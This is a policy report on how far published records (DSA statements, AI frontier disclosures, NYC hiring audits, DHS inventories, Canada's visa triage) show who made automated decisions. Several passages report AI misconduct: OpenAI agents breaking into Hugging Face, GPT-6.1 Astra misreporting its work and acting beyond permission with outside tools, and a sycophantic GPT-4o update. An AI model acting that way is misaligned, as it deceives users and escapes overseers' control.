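| Information source | Trusted flagger (an officially approved organisation that reports illegal content) | Who alerted the platform |
| Automated detection | No | Software did not find the content |
| Automated decision | Partially automated | Software played some part |
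| Countries | Germany, Portugal, Spain | Where the restriction applies |

The label "partially automated" could cover very different arrangements. Software might propose a removal that a moderator approves, or a moderator might remove one image and software then remove every copy. The form has no field for the moderator's job title or employer, or for who configured the software. Facebook explained in a report quoted in *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) that its AI typically removes or demotes a post "when confident enough that a post violates one of our Community Standards". Somebody chose how confident is enough, just as somebody chose 0.6 in the invented benefits office. The form has no field for that choice either, although it affects a great many posts.

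In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) graded whether the form's fields were enough to answer ten questions about a decision. They were enough to answer four in full, two in part and four not at all. Brandes first gave "Who or what decided?" partial credit because no field names the role or body that decided, then raised it to full credit because Brandes's own format for decision records sets no higher standard. The platform's name is enough for a user who wants to know which company to complain to, but partial credit seems fairer when the aim is to find where inside that company the decision was made.

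Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch. All of them gave the platform's name and the level of automation, but 18 did not explain why the item fell under the rule. On a stricter reading, only one explained this properly. It recorded that a browser extension was removed for requesting two named permissions that it did not use. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that its team did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement. Brandes concludes that requiring a field makes platforms fill it in but does not make them answer the question. These odd entries are real, but the proportions are rough because the sample is small, nearly all of it comes from a single day, and a language model did the grading before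 Brandes checked it.

Users may know more about their own cases than the public does. The DSA requires the statement sent to the user to include ways to challenge the decision, but the public database has no field for this information.

### The company's own rules

Platforms almost always enforce rules they wrote themselves. *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and found that 99.8% were based on the platform's terms and conditions rather than a law. A user who objects to a removal may be objecting to the rule itself. If so, the people to question are those who wrote it.

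It is often hard to tell which rule the platform applied. Each statement must have one of a fixed set of categories, such as scams, violence or protection of minors. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. A breach of any specific prohibition is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can accurately choose the catch-all nearly every time. The catch-all is the most reported category in the database.

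Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the categories. The model chose the catch-all most often, but a human reader agreed with fewer than a third of its labels in a test sample, so the overlap in the official list is better evidence. The researchers recommend different forms for different types of service, with more compulsory fields about the rule. This would help an outsider trace a removal to a particular clause, and then to the team responsible for it if the company identified that team.

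### Two accounts from the same company

Platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals for their moderation. Researchers can compare these totals with the database, because both are supposed to describe the same activity.

Early comparisons found poor agreement between the database and the platforms' own reports. Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, marked all its decisions as not automated, yet in its own report it attributed 74% of its actions against accounts to automated means. Facebook reported that it had removed 94% of violating content automatically, and Instagram 98%, but neither filed any statements recording a fully automated decision. TikTok reported more automation in the database, where 95% of removals were automated, than in its own report, where 45%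 were, although the periods only partly overlapped.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses human reviewers to check how accurate its software is, and might count this as human involvement in the decisions. Trujillo and colleagues disagree, because nobody intervenes when the software removes a particular post. Their view is more useful to the person whose post was removed, because a reviewer who checks a sample of past removals may help to improve the system but probably never saw that post.

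Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements from late 2023 and early 2024 and found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. That finding relies on the platforms' own labels, and TikTok alone filed about half of the statements in the first 100 days. Their finding that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the European Economic Area is probably more reliable, and it suggests that platforms seldom made separate choices for individual countries.

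In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the periodic reports and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the first of the new reports. The main comparison covered actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

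| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in its own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube listed more than 170 times as many actions in its transparency report as it filed in the database. X filed statements only about illegal content, so its nearly 21 million actions under its own terms are missing from the database. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest were much more consistent about the number of actions, but not about automation. Pinterest recorded nearly all its decisions as partially automated in the database, but attributed a very high share to automation alone in its report. Facebook and Instagram still had no fully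 automated decisions in the database, and X still marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it apparently made them on the day the content appeared.

The platforms must now also publish figures on how well their software works. YouTube reported that its automated moderation had a recall (the share of violating items it catches) of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. YouTube probably calculated the two figures differently, because otherwise the software would miss almost all the violating content that users post.

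Trujillo and colleagues could not determine which account was right or why the two differed. X might have made errors, interpreted the law differently for each document or counted over different periods. They suspect that separate teams at X prepare its statements and its reports, because the reports are much better. If so, the two teams may give different answers about who decided.

The errors matter because the label suggests whom to question. If a decision was manual, a moderator looked at the content and can perhaps explain what was wrong with it. If software made the decision, the people who trained it, wrote its instructions or set its threshold have to explain it. A user who believes X's label would look for a moderator, even though no moderator may have reviewed the content.

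Trujillo and colleagues want clearer definitions of full and partial automation, and automatic checks on reports before publication. The checks would catch missing answers and wrong codes, but not a false answer in the right format. Brandes tested this by inventing a record of a disagreement between people labelling data, then rewriting it so that everyone had agreed. The rewritten record still passed all four automatic checks. Only a comparison with records from elsewhere would have revealed the change.

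### What frontier developers must publish

Statements of reasons concern individual decisions by systems already in use. The developers of frontier models publish documents about an earlier decision, whether to release a model. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card describes a particular model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Companies first published these documents voluntarily, but lawmakers have since made parts of them compulsory.

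California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance and explains how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarizing the assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The law does not expressly require them to say which post approves a release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

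The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more specific about people, requiring a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law, with a start date of January 2027. Even the original wording covered responsibility for following the protocol, not for releasing a model, and a compliance officer could have no say in releases.

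The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to define who oversees the serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who provides independent assurance. Before putting a model on the market, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk and describes how they decided to proceed. The public may see only a summary of this report.

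| Rule | Internal governance | Approval of a release | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Practices for carrying out the framework | How risk assessments enter the decision; no approver required | The public, with redactions |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Senior staff responsible for compliance | No approver required | The public, with redactions; state officials |
| EU code of practice | Who oversees, manages, monitors and checks risk | How the company decided to proceed | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |

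The AI Office comes closer than the public to being a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can question the company and impose fines. It also gets the most useful document. A description of "how" a company decided could still leave out the person who made the decision, but the AI Office can ask who it was.

### What the companies say about their own decisions

Some companies have published more about approval than these laws expressly require. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, staff first report on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy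 gave the equivalent decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", a post created for the purpose.

These frameworks identify the decision-maker much more precisely than the British register's "senior responsible owner" entry does. An outsider can tell which post should approve a release, what advice it should receive and who can overrule it. OpenAI's framework is weaker in one respect, because the chief executive can designate anyone to decide. It also lets company leaders decide without the advisory group, so a reader cannot assume the group discussed a particular model.

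A framework describes how a company intends to make decisions, so a reader also needs an account of what happened with each model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that the model had to pass tests of whether it behaves as people intend before staff could use it. OpenAI's safety overview of the model gives the same description. Outsiders would otherwise have had no reason to suspect a decision at this point, since most rules concentrate on the public release. To judge how strict the requirement was, a reader would need to know who set the pass mark and who could waive it.

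OpenAI has also dated some of its decisions. In an account of Astra's development, it says it paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August 2026 under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI writes "we paused" and "we restarted", so the company takes responsibility as a whole. But a regulator with the date could ask who authorised the restart, and would have reason to doubt a claim that nobody remembered.

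Companies rarely publish internal disagreement, but OpenAI did after it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in spring 2025 because the update flattered users excessively. The company disclosed that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It said it had launched the update anyway because other tests and users' reactions were positive, and it called this the wrong decision. Readers can see from this account what evidence the decision-makers had and which part they discounted, but not who they were.

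California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel for such reports. It does not require developers to publish objections to a release. A reasonable argument for leaving this out is that people may speak less freely in meetings if they expect their remarks to appear in a system card. A company could avoid most of this problem by publishing the objection and the reply without naming the objector.

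### How much developers disclose overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compares developers more systematically. Its researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared reports about themselves, and the researchers prepared six more. The researchers scored all 13 reports against 100 indicators, worth one point each. They gave the companies a chance to respond before settling the results. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

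The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers then revised the indicators, so some of the fall may reflect harder questions. The score measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether its conduct was good. It may also favour companies that prepared their own reports, since these companies could include facts the researchers would not have found.

Most of the indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, and the model's abilities and distribution. A few bear more directly on responsibility, including how the company organises the staff who build the model, what oversight there is and how it protects whistleblowers. A company could disclose nothing about these three and still score 97, so the total is a poor guide to whether a developer has explained who makes its decisions. Readers can check that in the individual indicators.

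### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model planned for release in October. Zeff (2026) broke the news in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reporting that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The next day, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

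The press therefore supplied the planned date, the researchers' role and the reasons, with help from an official who agreed to an interview. Jain may have made the decision, recommended it or only explained it. Zeff attributes the decision to "OpenAI".

If the 2025 rules in OpenAI's framework still applied, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or to somebody he had designated. But that framework mainly covered severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It might not have covered a model that misleads users about its work, and OpenAI might then have followed some other procedure. Altman is the most likely person to ask, given the framework, but it doesn't prove that he made the decision.

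OpenAI had been more forthcoming about the earlier Astra model. In August it told reporters that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it was expanding safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also published its own account of the pauses in training, so outsiders could check what reporters wrote against a document the company was answerable for.

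The disclosure rules help little when a company cancels a release. California and the EU code tie their required reports to a model's release, so neither requires one for a model that stays inside the company. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are confidential, and ordinary dishonesty towards users would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. A developer could close this gap by publishing a one-page notice for each cancelled model, listing the tests it failed and the job title of whoever made the decision.

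## Do organisations produce the documents that the rules require?

An audit, assessment or register entry can help to trace a decision only if the organisation produces it. Researchers and public auditors have tried to find out how often organisations do. They can count the documents that exist, but they rarely know how many the rules require.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it each year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the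 rate for the group it selects most often. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can report a low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

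Other counts are also low. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports, covering 116 bias audits, by early November 2024. Their count suggests that more employers were publishing, but it does not give a compliance rate because they collected every audit they could find instead of checking a fixed list of employers.

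### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues explain why we can't conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. Each employer decides whether the city's rules cover its tool. They do so only if the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers rent the same tool. The first gives its score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 35% and references 25%. The second gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and references 30%. If neither lets the score override the other factors, only the first needs an audit. An applicant to both companies would be scored by the same software and could not see the weights.

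Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no document and can't tell whether the law required one. The term describes only what the public knows. An employer without a visible audit may have no such tool, or may have correctly decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may be unaware of the law or still waiting for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it keeps private to reduce its legal risk, or that it posted where the students did not find it. Notices are even harder to count, because employers may send them to applicants by email or post.

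The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that published audits did.

The employers' discretion also makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all of them showed impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This may be because the tools are fair, or because employers with worse results kept them private or decided that their tools were not covered. Those employers would have had a motive, because a published audit could help someone bring a discrimination claim, and no federal rule protects employers who publish one.

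Even a published audit may not show how much the tool affects the employer's decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole decision process. An audit of the tool alone would leave out how much weight the employer gives the tool's score, and whoever set that weight made one of the main decisions.

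### What the enforcers found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and violations can cost an employer $500 to $1,500 a day. But the department depends on complaints, and according to Wright and colleagues, the law gives it no power to investigate without one. They knew of no complaints when they published their study. This is unsurprising, since an applicant would have to suspect an employer of using a tool that it had not disclosed.

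In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors found 17 potential violations that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

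This is better evidence of non-compliance than the students' count, because two public bodies examined the same companies and reached very different results. But 32 companies is a small sample, and the auditors described the violations only as potential. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This left the regulator in much the same position as the students.

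The department committed to most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still pointing out the enforcement gaps.

A month later, the comptroller criticised how the city tracks its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare the tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the city's latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but we can't tell from that number how many tools the agencies left out.

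### Canada and the UK

Counts of Canadian impact assessments have the same weakness. Joanna Redden of Western University gathered news reports, parliamentary documents and the results of access-to-information requests for the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) Register, an independent database launched in 2024. The register listed 303 automated tools. By one estimate, only about twelve of them (4%) had a published assessment.

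The 4% estimate is a poor measure of compliance because not every tool in the database needs an assessment. Canada's directive covers federal systems that help make administrative decisions, and exempts those that departments bought or built before April 2020. The rate among tools that did need an assessment is probably higher, but finding out how much higher would require checking each tool.

The government's register does not establish whether departments publish the assessments they are required to. Fewer than half of its 409 systems were in production, and a department does not have to publish an assessment until a system is about to go into use. The register fields that Das and colleagues list do not include one for the assessment. If each entry linked to an assessment or explained why the system didn't need one, anyone could easily calculate the compliance rate.

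In the UK, nearly all of the 59 records on the register in May 2025 appeared after the government made them compulsory. The requirement evidently had an effect, but the compliance rate can't be calculated from the register because each department identifies its own qualifying tools and there is no complete public list of the tools in use.

### The rules for American federal agencies

Since 2020, an executive order has required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The current rules are in Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum requires most agencies to publish an inventory at least once a year. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

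Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that are presumed high-impact, including facial recognition in law enforcement, immigration risk assessments and the detection of benefit fraud. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition.

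Before a high-impact use begins, the agency must complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. This signature is more useful for tracing responsibility than Canada's question about whether a department has assigned accountability, because it links a particular person to the decision to go ahead. However, the memorandum does not require agencies to publish the assessments.

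It does require agencies to publish a summary of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, along with the reason. They must do the same for each waiver a chief AI officer grants to excuse a system from particular safeguards. An agency with no such decisions or waivers must publish that fact.

Agencies have often kept poor inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Department of Justice acknowledges its inventory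 is incomplete because it withheld some information under existing laws and policies.

### The Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for border control and immigration enforcement. Its AI inventory has received more outside scrutiny than most, partly because people have obtained the department's internal lists and compared them with the public one. Records released in a lawsuit show that DHS's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory showed 23, according to the legal publication Lawfare. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses on an internal list that DHS had left out of its public reporting without a formal justification. Some of these omissions may have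 been lawful, but the internal lists at least provide a total against which to check the public inventory.

GAO also examined two cybersecurity entries in an earlier inventory of AI at DHS and found that one of them was not AI.

In January 2026, DHS published a new inventory with just over 200 active AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 that DHS classed as high-impact and 108 that it did not. The other 46 belonged to categories presumed to be high-impact, but officials decided that they did not meet the definition. The department thereby exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that would otherwise have needed the safeguards.

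For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the tool only supported a decision. One of them is ELITE, a Palantir program that extracts addresses from warrants and other records to help officers find people. DHS wrote that it produces only address data and that this data is not a principal basis for any significant decision. Another is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border. DHS argued that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect.

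Froude (2026) disputes this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, arguing that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the tower's alerts determine where they go, and that an encounter with armed agents can seriously affect a migrant. Froude works for Democracy Forward, an advocacy group critical of the administration, but this argument is convincing. The tower appears to be the main basis for sending agents to a location, though it may not be the basis for an arrest, since they can still judge the situation when they arrive.

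*Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) examines a revised inventory that DHS posted in July, three months after the deadline for agencies to put the required safeguards in place or stop using high-impact systems that lacked them. DHS had filled in most of the missing answers about safeguards, but readers could not tell whether the systems had met the requirements between the deadline and July.

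Some entries had become less informative. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, reclassified a mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE relabelled a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted its answers too. Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are small and short, among other conditions, so relabelling was another way to remove a tool from the rules. However, DHS did explain one of its downgrades, and it reclassified a tool used in airport screening as high-impact.

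| Count | How the counters made it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 18 audits from 391 New York employers | Students searched as job seekers | How many published, not how many broke the law |
| 17 potential violations against the city's one | State auditors rechecked 32 companies | The city missed likely violations |
| 4% of 303 Canadian tools | Comparison with an independent database | Few assessments, but not how many were due |
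| 59 UK records | Government's own total | Growth, not coverage |
| 23 of about 42 ICE tools | Internal list against public list | Incomplete public reporting in 2024 |
| 46 of 97 DHS uses exempted | FedScoop's tally of the inventory | How often officials rebutted the presumption |

GAO and outside critics have judged DHS's AI inventory very differently. In February 2026, GAO found that the January version contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they argued that the public could not use the entries to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

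Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. For Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, ICE stated that it had established sufficient monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, but gave no results or error rate. ICE therefore answered the question on the form without showing how well the app works. GAO's finding also came before the July revision, in which DHS removed some of the information.

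DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment on either version. But an ICE spokesperson, asked about a $125 million surveillance contract, said that the agency's use of AI was subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements, and that it would check the contractor's use against the department's AI directive (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

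That directive may not constrain DHS much. Under a version that took effect in September 2026, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including its ban on improper mass surveillance. Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but Levinson-Waldman told Wilkinson that any competent official could put together a justification. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish waivers of its own safeguards, but it does not clearly require DHS to publish a waiver of a rule that exists only in the department's directive.

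### Who decides that a tool does not count?

In all four places, the organisation under scrutiny is the first to decide whether the rules apply, which requires it to judge how far its own tool influences a decision.

| Rule | What brings a tool within it | Who judges | What outsiders see if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Its output outweighs, overrules or replaces other factors | Employer | Nothing |
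| Canada's directive | It makes or supports an administrative decision | Department | No assessment; perhaps a register entry |
| UK standard | It significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or deals with the public directly | Department | Nothing |
| M-25-21 | Its output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Agency | An inventory entry and, for presumed uses, a reason |

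This arrangement is practical because only the employer or agency knows how its staff use a score, and a regulator could not examine every tool in advance. But a tool covered by the rules brings costs, publicity and perhaps lawsuits, so the organisation has an incentive to describe the tool's role as minor. The organisation can also change this description without changing the software. For example, an employer that reduces the weight of a score from 40% to 30% may no longer need an audit, and no public document will record who changed the weight or why.

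The invented benefits office would face the same temptation. M-25-21 presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, but the head of the fraud unit could argue that the real basis for an investigation is the judgement of caseworkers, who review every file. The office could then avoid the impact assessment, and nobody would have to sign to accept the risk.

### Possible remedies

Requiring agencies to publish their reasons for an exemption is a modest but valuable remedy. Froude could challenge the classification of the surveillance tower because DHS had published its reasoning, whereas New York's students had nothing comparable to dispute. Agencies may still ignore the requirement, as CBP apparently did with its identity tool, or repeat a standard phrase, so someone has to check the reasons and be able to reject them.

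New York could also require every employer above a certain size to post either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool. The statement would list any scoring tools the employer does use and how much weight it gives them. If this rule had applied to the 391 employers, the students could have counted a violation wherever an employer posted neither document. Some employers might post false statements, but an investigator could check those against hiring records.

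Lawmakers could instead cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much it influences the decision. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by saying that interviews matter more, but they would have to pay for audits of tools that barely affect anyone. Requiring a short public notice for every tool, and a full audit only for the influential ones, would avoid most of this expense.

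A more precise definition would also help. In August 2026, Kupor, the director of the federal government's personnel office, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). Under this guidance, agencies should ask where the justification for a decision actually came from. If officials approve an AI system's recommendations without examining the applicant's documents themselves, the use is high-impact, even if a person formally approves each result. An official who merely repeats the AI's reasons has not supplied independent ones.

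A job title and a signature are less likely to satisfy this test, and a reviewer can use it to identify which files to examine. But the guidance is meant to encourage agencies to adopt AI, and it advises them that résumé screening is generally not high-impact if officials review the record independently. Agencies still decide for themselves whether their officials do so. The hiring files that could prove them wrong are not public, so an inspector general or a body like New York's comptroller would have to examine a sample.

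Deciding that a tool is exempt is also a decision point. Under M-25-21, an official must put that decision in writing when the use belongs to a presumed category, so the agency should already know who made it. The agency could publish the official's job title beside the reason for the exemption.

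## Does a named human decision-maker show that a human decides?

The Department of Homeland Security exempted many of its AI tools from the federal safeguards, saying that they only supported decisions people made. Organisations make similar claims in many of the documents they publish, including the UK record for the Advances model. How far such a claim shows that a human decides depends on what the person could see and change, and on what others had already decided before the person received the file.

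### Canada's visa triage system

Anyone who needs a visa to visit Canada must be eligible, which includes being likely to leave at the end of the visit, and admissible, which concerns matters such as crime, security and health. In 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software to sort online applications from China and India. The software is separate from Chinook, the department's display tool. In January 2022, IRCC extended the software to all visitor visa applications from abroad and reported that it could assess routine files 87% faster (IRCC, 2022).

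*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes the first version. "Officer rules" picked out applications that showed signs of trouble or needed an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone, and sent them straight to an officer. A model then sorted the rest into three tiers. Tier 1 held the simplest applications. For these, the software approved eligibility, and an officer checked admissibility and made the final decision. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer decided both, and the software could not refuse anyone in any tier.

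The officer rules for Chinese applications came from IRCC's Beijing office, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government records. Software produced the model's rules by searching past applications for combinations of characteristics that had reliably led to approval or refusal. Analysts chose which characteristics the software could use. The officers who had decided those past applications also influenced the rules, presumably without knowing it. Somebody then had to decide how reliable a rule had to be before it could be used to approve an applicant, but neither Nalbandian nor Meurrens Law identifies who did.

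Nalbandian did get an unusually clear answer about who was responsible for the approvals. A Director General, a senior manager, formally authorised the officer rules and so became the "decision-maker of record" for every eligibility approval the system issued. Nalbandian questions why someone so distant from these decisions should be accountable for them, but the arrangement has a lot to recommend it, because the official who authorised the rules answers for their results. However, it covers only approvals, which few applicants complain about. If the rules sent an applicant for a full review and an officer then refused the visa, the record would show the officer's decision but nobody responsible for sending the applicant to that review.

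IRCC disclosed less in its impact assessment of a similar system for work permits, where it gave the respondent's name as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A".

| Decision point | In the visa triage system | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Handle rising numbers of applications faster | The department; no post identified |
| Buying or building | Build hundreds of models and choose one | The department's data team |
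| Choosing data and target | Learn from past approvals and refusals | Analysts |
| Setting the threshold | How reliable a rule must be to approve eligibility | Nobody identified |
| Fitting the output into a procedure | Skip the officer's eligibility review in Tier 1 | A Director General approved the officer rules |
| Acting on a case | Grant or refuse the visa | Visa officer |
| Hearing an appeal | Reconsider the refusal, or review it in court | The department; the Federal Court |
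| Changing or stopping the system | Retrain the model when trends change | The department; no post identified |

### Who decides which files get close scrutiny?

IRCC does not tell officers the triage rules or show them the system's analysis, which should stop the sorting from influencing them, but officers can still work out part of the result. In the pilot, IRCC told them not to revisit an automatic eligibility approval unless they came across information that affected it, so they must have known which files had one. A file without an approval was therefore probably one that the system had not classified as routine.

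Each day IRCC also gave officers a random 10% of Tier 1 files without revealing that the system had approved them. This only slightly weakens the signal that a file sent to an officer was not automatically approved. If 400 of every 1,000 applications were in Tier 1, officers would assess eligibility in 640 files, and 600 of those (94%) would be ones the system had not approved. IRCC trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval is no reason to refuse, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. The briefing contains no evidence on whether the training works.

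The random checks are a good idea because they show what an officer would decide without help. Up to February 2020, officers agreed with the system 99% of the time. But IRCC drew this sample only from Tier 1, so it measured how often the system approved someone an officer would have refused. It could not show how often the system sent a straightforward applicant for a full review, which is the mistake that delays applicants.

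Since 2023 IRCC has also used a tool that searches confirmed fraud cases for patterns. The department uses these patterns to choose applications for extra verification. Officers do not receive the tool's output directly, and they still make every refusal, but the people who set the triage rules and choose the fraud patterns strongly influence which applicants the officers examine closely.

IRCC does not regard sorting alone as a decision that needs an assessment. Its *Uses of technology across the department* lists an impact assessment as "Not required" for the tool that sorts study permit applications. The department also keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud, but says that lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review them first (IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*). Having so many reviewers may well improve the rules, but it also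 makes it harder to say who chose them.

### What applicants could work out

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official account of the visa system with what applicants said about it. Das also led the study of Canada's AI register. The researchers analysed IRCC's impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research agency. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts (about 5% of the total) in the three topics specific to visitor visas.

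Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions asked for a long-form answer. IRCC's score put the system in Level II (moderate impact). IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications. It gave little detail about which characteristics the model uses or how the sorting affects applicants. IRCC also described bias tests and audit trails, but many of these materials are not public.

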